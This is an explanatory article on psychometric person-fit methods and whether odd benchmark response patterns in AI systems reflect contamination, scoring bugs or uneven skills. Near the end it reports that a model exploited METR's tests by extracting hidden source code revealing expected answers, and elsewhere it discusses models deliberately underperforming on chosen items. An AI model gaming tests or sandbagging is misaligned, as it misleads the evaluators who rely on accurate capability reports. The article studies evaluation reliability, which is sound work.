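# Do unusual AI response patterns signal anomalies or different skills?

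## What does it mean for a response pattern to misfit?

Person-fit analysis is a branch of psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests. It examines which questions a respondent answered correctly, not just how many. Psychometricians use it to find respondents with unexpected combinations of right and wrong answers, such as a pupil who solves the hard problems at the end of an arithmetic test but fails the easy ones at the start. They developed the methods for people, and researchers now apply the same formulas to language models.

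Suppose a test has five questions. One asks how many eggs three of the trays in a photograph can hold, another asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and the other three are research-level mathematics problems. An AI system solves all three mathematics problems but gets both picture questions wrong, so it scores three out of five. A good mathematician might also score three, by getting both picture questions right and solving one of the mathematics problems. Most people would find the mathematician's result much easier to believe.

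The test is invented, but systems with roughly this mixture of strengths exist. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the same model counting questions that three human annotators had each answered correctly. It solved 27.5% of them, even though a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. The figure exaggerates the weakness somewhat, because the researchers had first removed the questions that AI models already handled well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on a broader set of 544 elementary prompts, including the mugs question, and found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A leading system that misses two easy questions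 out of two has therefore either failed by chance or met a kind of easy question that it tends to miss.

### Items, ability and difficulty

Psychometricians call each question an item. Suppose they list the items from easy to hard and write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The AI system's response pattern is then 00111, and the mathematician's is 11100, assuming the problem solved was the easiest of the three. The first pattern is odd only because the items are ordered from easy to hard, so that order needs some basis other than intuition.

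Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer based on the respondent's ability, written θ (theta), and the item's properties, chiefly its difficulty, written b. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so one can be meaningfully subtracted from the other.

Test makers estimate both ability and difficulty from data, through a procedure called calibration. They give the items to a group of respondents, the reference population, and record the results as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. A computer program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable. When later respondents take the test, the difficulties can be held fixed, so only the new respondents' abilities need to be estimated.

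Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, did this with 71 language models as the reference population and 1,100 medical exam questions as the items, 100 for each of 11 topics. Within every topic, an item's estimated difficulty, b, correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the share of the 71 models that got it wrong, so a "hard" item in their study is roughly one that most of those models failed. The ability scale is also relative to these models. Its average is set at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, so a system with a θ of 1 is one standard deviation above the group's average.

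The simplest IRT model bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and has one parameter per item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a right answer and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. A respondent one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a respondent one unit below has a 27% chance. In the Rasch model, the estimate of ability depends only on how many items the respondent got right, so the patterns 11100 and 00111 earn the same θ. The second pattern is strange, but the ability estimate does not reflect this, so a separate number is needed to measure it.

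The two-parameter logistic model, which Luo and colleagues used, adds a discrimination parameter, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a respondent one unit above the item's difficulty, P is 88% if a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5. An item with a low a barely separates strong respondents from weak ones, so a wrong answer from a strong respondent is less surprising. The extra parameter seems worth including for AI systems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of language models on translated benchmarks, fitted both versions to 53 slices of data, and the two-parameter model fitted better on every one. Neither formula accounts for guessing. A respondent who knows nothing still has a one in four chance on a four-option question, but in both formulas P falls towards zero as ability decreases.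 A three-parameter version adds a minimum value for P.

All these models rest on assumptions that *The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979) set out for the psychometrics of its day. The test must measure a single ability (unidimensionality). Once that ability is known, the answer to one item must give no further information about the answer to another (local independence). The chance of success must also follow a curve of the specified shape. A response pattern misfits if it would rarely occur when all these assumptions held for the respondent.

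### Counting the reversals

The oldest way to measure how odd a pattern is doesn't use probabilities. In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologist Louis Guttman studied scales on which you can tell every answer from a person's total score. On such a scale, a respondent who gets three items right gets the three easiest right, and psychometricians now call 11100 a Guttman pattern. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025) also describes the reversed Guttman pattern, in which the respondent gets only the hardest items right, as in the AI system's 00111.

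For patterns between the two extremes, one can count Guttman errors. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the respondent missed the easier one and solved the harder one. The pattern 11100 has none, and 11010 has one, because the respondent missed the third item and solved the fourth. In 00111, the respondent missed two items and solved three harder ones. Each miss forms an error with each success, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 errors, the most possible for a score of three on five items.

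The maximum number of Guttman errors depends on the respondent's score. With one right answer out of five it is four, so a raw count of four can be the worst possible pattern for one respondent and a moderately bad one for another. Counting also treats all reversals alike. Missing an item and solving one that is barely harder is unremarkable, yet it adds as much to the count as failing to count mugs and solving a problem in research mathematics. Rudner and Wright (1995), in *Diagnosing Person Misfit*, criticize Sato's 1975 caution index, a close relative of the Guttman count, on the same grounds. They note that items of equal difficulty have no true order, so they raise the index for reasons unrelated to the respondent.

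### From probabilities to a misfit statistic

The most familiar statistic that does take the spacing into account is l_z, the standardised log-likelihood, also called Zh. Quantargo's *personfit*, a documentation page for the widely used IRT software package mirt, traces Zh to a 1985 paper by Drasgow, Levine and Williams. *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit Z-Statistics for the Rasch Testlet Model*, by Lin, Jiang and colleagues, traces l_z to the same paper.

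Suppose that calibration has put the difficulties of the five items at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that the Rasch model applies. The ability estimate for a score of three is then about 0.59, the value of θ at which the five probabilities of a right answer add up to three. From the easiest item to the hardest, those probabilities are 93%, 83%, 64%, 40% and 20%.

The probability of a whole pattern is the product of the probabilities of its responses. For 11100 it is 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.64 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 0.24. For 00111 it is 0.07 × 0.17 × 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.20, or about 0.0006. Statisticians prefer the natural logarithm of this product, the log-likelihood l, because it turns the product into a sum. Here l is −1.43 for the first pattern and −7.43 for the second.

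A raw log-likelihood is hard to read, since every additional item lowers it. The remedy is to compare it with what the IRT model itself predicts for a respondent of this ability:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

E(l) is the average log-likelihood over all the patterns such a respondent might produce, weighted by probability, and SD(l) is the corresponding standard deviation. If P is an item's chance of success, E(l) is the sum over the items of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P), and SD(l)² is the sum of P(1 − P)(ln(P / (1 − P)))². In the example, E(l) is −2.53 and SD(l) is 1.11. The pattern 11100 is therefore slightly more probable than average, with an l_z of about 1.0, while 00111 has an l_z of about −4.4.

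| Pattern, easy to hard | Guttman errors | Expected share of respondents who score three | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 0 | 56% | 1.0 |
| 11010 | 1 | 21% | 0.1 |
| 10101 | 3 | 2.8% | −1.7 |
| 10011 | 4 | 1.0% | −2.6 |
| 00111 | 6 | 0.14% | −4.4 |

Under the Rasch model, only about one in 720 respondents with that score would produce the AI system's pattern, 00111. The number of Guttman errors tracks the pattern's probability here because neighbouring items are exactly one unit apart in difficulty, so each additional error divides the probability by about 2.7. Six errors make 00111 some 400 times less probable than 11100. If the five difficulties were a tenth of a unit apart, the same six errors would make it less than twice as improbable as 11100, which would be no reason to examine it further.

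An l_z near 0 is typical, and strongly negative values mean misfit. In a 1997 note titled *Lz*, John Linacre sets the cutoff at −2. Luo and colleagues set it at −1.96, the point below which 2.5% of a normal distribution lies. That percentage is only approximate for l_z because the ability in the formula is estimated from the same answers, which distorts the distribution. Lin and colleagues credit Snijders with a corrected version, l_z*. Five items are also too few for real use, and Strugatski and Alexandron give 20 as the usual minimum.

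A pattern can also misfit by being too regular. IRT models are probabilistic, so they predict some slips on easy items and some lucky successes on hard ones, and a perfect Guttman pattern is improbable over a long test. Rudner and Wright suggest two causes. With a time limit, slow and careful workers get all the early items right and never reach the late ones, which then look harder than they are. Pupils may also have mastered everything their teachers covered and nothing else. High positive values of l_z should reveal such patterns, but in practice l_z rises much less for overly regular patterns than it falls for disordered ones. In the five-item example, even the most regular pattern only reaches 1.0. Linacre tried the statistic on simulated strings of 20 answers, each graded from 0 to 3. Of five strings built to be too regular, one passed the threshold of 2. The grossly disordered strings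 all fell below −2, and the most extreme reversal, with the lowest grade on the ten easiest items and the highest grade on the ten hardest, scored −23.35.

### Whose difficulty?

Every number in the table above depends on the five item difficulties, which came from a reference population. Suppose a second team calibrates the same items on AI systems that mostly solve the mathematics problems and mostly fail on the pictures, so that the order of difficulty is exactly reversed. The AI system and the mathematician with two correct counts and one solved problem give the same answers as before, but their patterns change because the items are in a new order. The AI system's pattern is now 11100, with no Guttman errors and an l_z of 1.0. The mathematician's is 00111, with an l_z of −4.4.

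Published studies differ in whom they take as the norm. Strugatski and Alexandron wanted to catch students who use chatbots to cheat. They took 931 high-school students' answers to a chemistry test and added chatbot answers until these made up about 5% of the data. The students' answers therefore almost entirely determined the order of difficulty, and misfit meant answering unlike a student. Strugatski and Alexandron note that the method weakens as cheating spreads, because a pattern that becomes common is no longer aberrant. Luo and colleagues took 71 language models as the norm, with no people involved, so misfit meant answering unlike other language models. A system could easily misfit in one of these senses and fit in the other.

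Changing the form of the items can have a similar effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared the difficulty of items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional knowledge, across seven languages. Relative to English, difficulty shifted significantly for 21% of the items in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. The average shift in Swahili was 2.7 units, which in many real tests would be more than enough for the easiest and fourth-easiest items to trade places. Some of these shifts may have occurred because translation altered the questions. Either way, a Swahili response pattern scored against the English difficulties could look disordered only because different questions were hard in Swahili.

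### Misfit and its cause

Misfit means that a response pattern is improbable, but it does not show why the pattern occurred. Trabin and Weiss illustrate this with two kinds of examinee who had concerned earlier researchers. One is weak and copies the answers to several difficult items from an abler neighbour. The other is very able but not yet fluent in English, and misreads some easy questions. Both answer too many hard items correctly relative to easy ones. Although the copier's score is too high and the language learner's is too low, l_z is negative for both.

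A misfitting response pattern does not by itself show what caused it. Luo and colleagues tested a small model tuned for programming that got 9.6% of the easy medical items right and 13.7% of the medium ones. They suggest that systems of this sort respond to the surface format of a question more than to its difficulty, but add that their diagnostic establishes the pattern, "not its underlying cause". Later, in their advice to practitioners, they write that the errors of such systems "are driven by surface-format sensitivity", although the analysis between the two statements includes no experiment that varied the format of the questions. They do show that weak systems with three or more correct answers on very hard items mostly fall below the −1.96 line. But that result nearly follows from how the statistic works, and blind guessing on multiple-choice questions could also produce it, because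 the formula makes no allowance for guessing.

Trabin and Weiss looked directly for causes of misfit. They gave 151 college students a 216-item vocabulary test, grouped the items by difficulty, and compared each student's proportion of correct answers at each level with the curve predicted by a three-parameter model. The predictions were good for over 90% of the students. The students also reported their motivation, their anxiety and how hard they found the test, but none of these correlated significantly with the degree of misfit. With so few misfitting students, the study had little chance of finding a link. Trabin and Weiss thought a significant departure from the curve more likely meant that additional dimensions were affecting that student in the testing situation. These could include a second ability as well as a disturbance.

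## Why would a misfitting pattern be read as cheating or a bug?

Psychometricians have long used person fit to look for misconduct. In 2018 Wollack and Schoenig listed it among five statistical approaches to detecting fraud in educational tests (cited in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, 2026). *Re-interpreting aberrant responses in educational and psychological assessments* (Maddox and Zumbo, 2026) traces this suspicion further back. In 1946 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described habits such as guessing and rushing. He thought they arose from the interaction between a person and the form of a test, and he wanted to remove the test features that encouraged them. Berg replied in 1957 that item content was unimportant and that deviant answers revealed an abnormal person. In 1979 a handbook by Wright and Stone sorted misfitting patterns into "sleeping", "fumbling", "guessing" and "plodding".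 Maddox and Zumbo find that recent papers are closer to Berg, Wright and Stone than to Cronbach, and use labels such as careless, dishonest and lazy.

Researchers have applied the same suspicion to AI systems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) computed l_z for language models on a safety benchmark and proposed it as a way to audit models. They note that in human testing, failing easy items while passing hard ones can indicate cheating or carelessness. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 18 models with the probabilities from a fitted IRT model. They call the most surprising answers "candidates for contamination, leakage, or data-quality issues", though surprise alone does not show that any of these occurred.

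### The steps from misfit to a misleading score

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The items' order of difficulty holds for this respondent.
2. One ability drives all the answers.
3. Chance cannot explain the pattern.
4. So something interfered with the answering.
5. So the score misleads.

The difficulty order is easiest to defend for respondents who resemble the reference population. One can check whether that population follows a single order. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks models by their overall success and items by how many models solve them, then measures how far individual answers depart from that ordering. It accepts a set of responses if these inversion rates are at most 0.3. But the rates describe the whole table, so one model with a completely different order, among a hundred that agree, would hardly change them, and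 a model released later is not in the table. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that even a change of language can alter the order.

It is more reasonable to assume that a test measures one ability when scores on its different parts rise and fall together. Across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities, while three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, even tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If an analyst put both benchmarks on one scale, a model could look inconsistent merely because it was very cautious. Li and colleagues list assuming a single ability per domain as a limitation of their work. One of their domains combines medicine, engineering,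 the humanities and short factual questions, so a surprising success there might only mean that a model is stronger in one of those subjects.

A value below the −1.96 cutoff is weaker evidence against chance than it may seem. Luo and colleagues examined 781 response patterns, one for each pairing of model and topic. At the nominal rate of 2.5%, about 20 of these would fall below the cutoff even if nothing were wrong. The nominal rate is only approximate, both for l_z and for other person-fit statistics. Meijer and Sijtsma report in *Methodology Review* that, outside the Rasch model, most person-fit statistics do not follow their theoretical distributions on short and moderately long tests.

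A simulation in *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics* shows how much the number of flagged examinees depends on the statistic. It generated 500 examinees' answers to a 50-item test, with no cheating or other disturbance. At its usual cutoff, l_z flagged nine examinees (1.8%). Outfit, another common statistic, flagged 64 (12.8%). Outfit squares the gap between each answer (1 or 0) and the probability P of a correct answer, divides by P(1 − P), and averages the results over the items. A miss on a very easy item therefore adds far more than an expected answer does.

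Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their cutoff at the 10th percentile of 171 models they took to be genuine, rather than relying on the theoretical distribution. About 17 of those models therefore fall below the cutoff by construction. They describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine needlessly.

If the difficulty order is right, the responses depend on a single ability, and chance is ruled out, then something must have interfered. But misfit is itself evidence against the first two assumptions, so an analyst who takes them for granted rules out innocent explanations without examining them. Maddox and Zumbo therefore ask analysts to identify unexpected responses impartially, then explain them in a separate step, with a high burden of proof before anyone alleges cheating.

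The familiar explanations for misfit are shaky even for people. If misfit came from lasting habits of carelessness or plodding, the same students should misfit repeatedly. Panayides compared students' results on two mathematics tests, using six cutoffs, and found that the same students did not misfit on both. *Exploring the reasons for aberrant response patterns in classroom maths tests* looked for links between misfit and motivation, language competency, study time and many other factors. Only ability, the student's teacher, and test anxiety combined with gender showed some association with misfit.

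### How each cause would produce the pattern

In the earlier example, an AI system solved three research-level mathematics problems and missed two picture questions. If the problems and their solutions were in its training data, it may have recalled the answers. If a software fault kept the pictures from reaching it, it had nothing to count. Either event could help produce the pattern 00111, but so could a real combination of strong mathematics and weak counting.

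A leak produces unexpected successes on hard questions only when it includes hard questions and the reference population did not also benefit from it. Li and colleagues tested a case favourable to detection, in which they took hard questions that weak models had failed and changed some of the recorded answers from wrong to right. When they used a calibration made before the changes, an altered answer ranked as more suspicious than an unaltered one over 99.5% of the time. Detection weakened when they recalibrated on the altered data, because the false successes had shifted the estimates of ability and difficulty.

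Other leaks are harder to detect from response patterns. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), easy items are plausibly more likely to recur online because they are shorter and more formulaic. A weak model that has memorised easy items gains marks on questions a stronger model would also get right, so its pattern doesn't look unusual. If the reference models have seen an item too, calibration underestimates its difficulty, and a correct answer is unsurprising. *BenchMarker* (2026) found lower estimated difficulty for contaminated items, though this could also be because easy items leak more often. According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), newer and more capable models are also more exposed to leaks. Their successes on leaked hard items are easy to mistake for ability.

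Lucky guesses can also produce correct answers to hard questions. Suppose an AI model faces ten four-option questions, each three units above its ability. Under the Rasch model, it has a 5% chance of answering each one correctly and about a 1% chance of getting three or more right. If it guesses blindly, the chance of getting three or more right is 47%.

Failures on easy questions often have mundane causes. A system may refuse a simple chemistry question because it names a poison, or run out of time halfway through a long calculation. If the test software records both as wrong answers, they look like gaps in knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead removed responses that their scoring tools could not judge. Of the 169 models with responses on all eight benchmarks, 35 were missing at least one response for this reason.

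The software that extracts a final answer from a longer response can also fail, for example when it is set up to find a single letter and the model writes out the option in words. *Is Aberrant Response Behavior a Stable Characteristic of Students* describes a human counterpart, an able student who uses the right method but miscopies the result and scores zero on that question. With right-or-wrong marking, that one slip may make the whole pattern aberrant, especially on a short test.

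A wrong answer key can create both kinds of surprise. If the error enters after calibration, able systems answer an easy item correctly but are marked wrong. If the error was there from the start, the item looks hard because most good respondents are marked wrong, and a weak system that gives the same wrong answer as the key appears to have solved a hard item. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) presents a method for finding items whose results are inconsistent with the rest of a test, but the method is not designed to distinguish a wrong key from an ambiguous question or an item that measures something else. Flawed items also don't always look weak. In *BenchMarker*, items with writing errors or shortcuts to the answer had higher discrimination than others.

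A system that deliberately underperforms on selected items will fail some easy ones, but one that holds back evenly will look like an honest but weaker system.

Uneven skills or a difficulty scale borrowed from people can produce a misfitting pattern without any cheating or bug. In *Diagnosing Person Misfit*, Rudner and Wright allow for "special knowledge" behind a weak pupil's unexpected successes and "special ignorance" behind a strong pupil's unexpected failures. An AI system may have both. If the test items were ordered by how hard people find them, the system's answers may also be perfectly regular under a different order of difficulty that nobody has estimated.

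### How likely is contamination once a model is flagged?

A person-fit cutoff controls how often ordinary respondents are flagged, but an evaluator usually wants to know the probability that a flagged respondent cheated, which also depends on how common cheating is. *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests* (Linden and Lewis, 2015) therefore proposed reporting the odds of cheating given the evidence, instead of p-values. *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2025) based a decision rule on the probability of cheating given the evidence.

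When contamination is rare, a misfit test can flag more clean models than contaminated ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of models are contaminated and that the test flags 60% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones. Among 4,000 models, it would flag 120 of the 200 contaminated models and 190 of the 3,800 clean ones. Of the 310 flagged models, 120, or 39%, would be contaminated.

Now suppose that 30% of the clean models have unusual skill profiles, and that the test flags half of these.

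| Invented group of models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 200 | 120 |
| Clean, ordinary profile | 2,660 | 133 |
| Clean, unusual profile | 1,140 | 570 |
| All | 4,000 | 823 |

The test catches as many contaminated models as before, but they now make up only about 15% of the flagged models. Over two thirds of the flagged models are clean systems with unusual profiles. These percentages also depend on how many models are contaminated overall. If 30% were contaminated instead of 5%, contaminated models would make up 84% of the flagged ones without the unusual profiles and 58% with them.

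Simulations in psychometrics usually resemble the simpler case. *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics* simulated 500 examinees and turned 50 of below-average ability into cheaters by giving them right answers to the ten hardest items. Outfit flagged 84 people, of whom 37 had cheated, while l_z flagged 47, of whom 40 (85%) had cheated. All four of the statistics compared missed the same three cheaters, the ones with the highest estimated abilities. However, all the honest examinees answered according to the same IRT model with the same difficulties, so the simulation cannot show how often l_z would flag an honest respondent whose skills are arranged differently.

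### Improbable or misleading?

Even when something interfered, the score may still be good enough to use. Psychometricians disagreed in 2001 about whether person-fit statistics should address whether a score is usable. In a review that year, Meijer and Sijtsma said the objective was to detect patterns that are improbable under an IRT model or compared with the other patterns in a sample. They criticised outfit and a related statistic, infit, for failing to rank patterns by their probability.

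In the five-item test with difficulties from −2 to 2, the pattern 01110 is almost three times as probable as 10011, yet its outfit is worse, at 3.2 against 2.5, because outfit heavily penalises the miss on the easiest item. The l_z statistic puts the two patterns in the right order, so it is better for finding the least probable patterns.

*Person Fit Statistics*, a note from the school of psychometrics built on Rasch's model, accepts the criticism but questions its relevance. It argues that an improbable pattern need not be misleading, "and vice-versa", and that test users need to know how much the misfit disturbs the estimate of ability.

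The l_z statistic can flag a response pattern when estimated ability has shifted only a little, and it can miss much larger shifts. Take a 100-item test with 20 items at each of the same five difficulties, and a respondent with an ability of 0.59 who answers just as the Rasch model predicts. If an extraction fault turns five right answers on the easiest items into wrong ones, l_z drops from 0 to about −2.3, which is past the usual cutoff. The ability estimate falls by only 0.30, to 0.29, which is a little more than one standard error. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on every item, the estimated abilities shifted by a median of 1.69 units, but l_z flagged only 35% of the runs.

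The Rasch note also recommends flagging overly regular patterns, which may matter for AI systems too. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and language-model answers to questions on computer and mobile-device skills. Infit has an expected value of 1, and low values mean too little randomness. It fell below 0.70 in 43% and 53% of the generated records on the two scales, against 38% and 37% of the human ones. With only seven items per scale, low values were evidently common even in human records, but a search for disordered patterns alone would have missed the difference.

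Cheating and other unexpected responses can change a test's overall results greatly or hardly at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code with information about the expected answer. When METR counted these attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Rudner reported that removing unexpected response patterns from a large American school assessment hardly changed its overall conclusions, although individual pupils' scores could still have been wrong.

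The two camps agree more than their definitions suggest. Meijer observes in *Trait level estimation for nonfitting response vectors* that researchers had paid more attention to how often person-fit statistics detect misfit than to how inaccurate the ability estimates become. Meijer and Sijtsma also endorse four possible responses to misfit, which the Rasch note quotes with approval. A tester can report separate ability estimates for parts of the test, correct the pattern and estimate again, withhold the result and retest, or decide that the error is too small to matter. For the AI system with the pattern 00111, separate results would be three out of three in mathematics and none out of two in counting. The total of three is a correct count of its right answers, but it becomes misleading when someone converts it into an ability of 0.59 and infers a 93% chance of success on the easiest picture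 question.

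## Does difficulty measured on people carry over to AI systems?

The 93% prediction for the easiest picture question assumes that a question most people get right is also easy for an AI system. The argument that misfit indicates a misleading score relies on the same assumption, that the items' order of difficulty holds for the respondent. Several teams have checked this by giving the same items to people and to language models. On some tests, the models tended to fail the items that people found hard, but on others the two orders of difficulty were almost unrelated.

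### Chatbots that answer unlike students

The first comparisons came from researchers who wanted to catch cheating students. In 2024 the machine learning engineer Ben Sorenson and the chemist Ken Hanson published *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*. They gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 questions from five semesters of exams and compared its answers with real students' answers, according to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024). ChatGPT always got certain questions right and others wrong, which gave it total scores like an ordinary student's.

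Weak students typically solve only the easy questions, but ChatGPT sometimes missed every easier question on an exam and solved every hard one. Its response patterns were so unusual that Sorenson and Hanson could identify its answer sheets using the Rasch model and fit statistics, with almost no false alarms among the students.

Strugatski and Alexandron point out that this study covered only ChatGPT 3.5 and relied on a single statistic, outfit. Their own study used the 22-item chemistry test and a 20-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered both exams 20 times, in a new session each time.

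Strugatski and Alexandron then computed four person-fit statistics. G is the number of Guttman errors, and G* rescales that number to run from 0 to 1. U3 is 0 for a Guttman pattern and 1 for a reversed one, and ZU3 is the standardised version of U3. When chatbots made up 5% of the respondents, all four statistics were significantly higher for every chatbot than for the students on both exams.

The significance tests treat 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 separate test takers, but the runs share the same strengths and weaknesses. The tests therefore give good evidence about these three chatbots and much weaker evidence about chatbots in general. The three also differed from one another, with ChatGPT-4o showing the most distinctive patterns on the chemistry test and Gemini on the entrance exam.

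In both studies, the chatbots were simply answering the questions. A flag is still useful to a teacher who wants to know whether a student or a chatbot produced the answers. But for someone evaluating the chatbot itself, the flag shows only that the chatbot does not answer like a student.

### Which questions changed places?

A person-fit statistic describes a whole response pattern but doesn't identify which items make it unusual. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) looks for those items with a method that test makers normally use to find biased questions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a wordy mathematics problem may be harder for second-language readers than for native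 speakers who are just as good at mathematics.

The researchers used the chemistry test again, with its 931 students, and a 40-item version of the entrance exam section. They added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the three earlier chatbots. They gave each of the six the exam as a PDF 20 times and asked for a list of final answers. The researchers counted skipped questions and invalid answers as wrong.

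They then fitted a logistic regression to each item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a right answer. R is the rest score, the number of other items the respondent got right, used as a measure of ability. G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a chatbot and a student with the same rest score have the same chance of success. If only β₂ is nonzero, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability. If β₃ is nonzero, the advantage changes with ability and may shift from one group to the other. Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged an item if either group term was statistically significant and the two together improved the fit by at least a set amount.

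They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items. In chemistry, items 12, 16, 17 and 19 favoured the chatbots, while items 5, 6, 7, 14, 15 and 22 favoured the students. Advantages in both directions largely cancel out in a total score. Averaged over the 22 items, the students got 71% right and the chatbots 76%.

To see how often the method raises false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times per exam. Both groups then came from the same population, so any flagged item was a false alarm. Logistic regression produced no false alarms on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, items 5, 9 and 10 were each falsely flagged in over 10% of the runs. Success on these items was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.11. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore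 recommend using the method only on items where this correlation is at least 0.20, which rules out item 5.

They also tried an older method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, which groups respondents into bands of similar ability and compares chatbots with students inside each band. It flagged the same 20 items as the regression, but the published results give the advantage to the opposite group on every one. In chemistry, the table lists a chatbot advantage on exactly the eight items where the chatbots had the lower success rate, while the regression's directions match the raw success rates on all ten flagged items. Zeinfeld and colleagues see such reversals as a benefit of controlling for ability, but a reversed sign somewhere in the analysis seems more likely because the two groups had similar overall scores.

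Two chemistry experts then studied the flagged chemistry items. Several of those that favoured the chatbots can mislead students. Students can get item 12 wrong if they think that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions, and item 17 if they consider the mass of a piece of metal but forget the rest of the system. Item 16 requires tracking a solution's concentration through several steps, and item 19 requires assigning oxidation states by rule.

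The experts linked the students' advantage on items 6 and 7 to pictures. These items involve reading diagrams that leave out the solvent molecules, or matching labels to drawings of a solution. Items 14 and 15 depend on details of wording. In item 15, the remark that the gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions" is a hint that the volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas.

These explanations are plausible, but the experts already knew which group each item favoured, and they did not check whether unflagged items had the same features. They attribute the chatbots' trouble with item 14 partly to its long calculation, but item 16 also has several steps, and the chatbots solved it 92% of the time, against 43% for the students. The experts do not discuss item 22, on which the chatbots had their lowest success rate, 24% against the students' 66%. The chatbots were asked for only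 a list of answers, which may also have hurt them on calculations because they could not write out their working in the reply.

Zeinfeld and colleagues caution that the newer models' very high scores may partly reflect leakage, meaning exposure to the items during training, in which case some of the apparent strengths would be memory. Leakage could also create apparent weaknesses by raising a chatbot's rest score, which would make its results on unleaked items look poor for its supposed ability. Leakage is a less convincing explanation for item 6, which the chatbots solved only 48% of the time although 92% of the students got it right.

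### The same answers in two orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of difficulty order can matter. Suppose a chatbot solves items 16, 17 and 20 of the chemistry test and misses items 6, 7 and 14. These six items were chosen because their ranks differ most between the students and the chatbots, based on success rates from Zeinfeld and colleagues.

| Item | Students' success rate | Chatbots' success rate | Invented chatbot |
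|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 67% | wrong |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | wrong |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | wrong |
| 20 | 55% | 100% | right |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | right |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | right |

The table lists the items from easiest to hardest for students. In that order the pattern is 000111, which has nine Guttman errors, the most possible. Items 20, 17 and 16 are the easiest three for the chatbots, so when the items are ordered by difficulty for chatbots, the same answers give 111000, which has no Guttman errors.

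The success rates also give a rough idea of how surprising the answers are. If the six answers are independent, a student with average student success rates would produce this combination about once in 19,000 attempts, and a chatbot with average chatbot success rates would produce it about once in 12.

Across all 22 items, the chatbots' difficulty order is nearly unrelated to the students' order. The rank correlation between them is about 0.05, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. With the items in the students' order, the same rough arithmetic applied to the whole test gives about 22 expected Guttman errors for an average student and about 43 for an average chatbot run. With the items in the chatbots' order, the figure for the chatbot run drops to about 12, partly because the chatbots' own answers determined that order.

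The chatbots' order is also an average over six systems. The newer three scored much higher than the older three, so the older three probably gave most of the wrong answers and largely determined the order. A current system might not fit either order well.

### Exams on which human difficulty partly carries over

Human difficulty was a better guide in some larger studies. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for people was known. They used 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, 1,385 from the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college admission test), and over 2,000 from two tests of reading and language. They fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was for them, then compared these estimates with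 the human difficulties. The rank correlation was 0.39 in mathematics, 0.30 and 0.31 on the two reading tests, and 0.13 in medicine.

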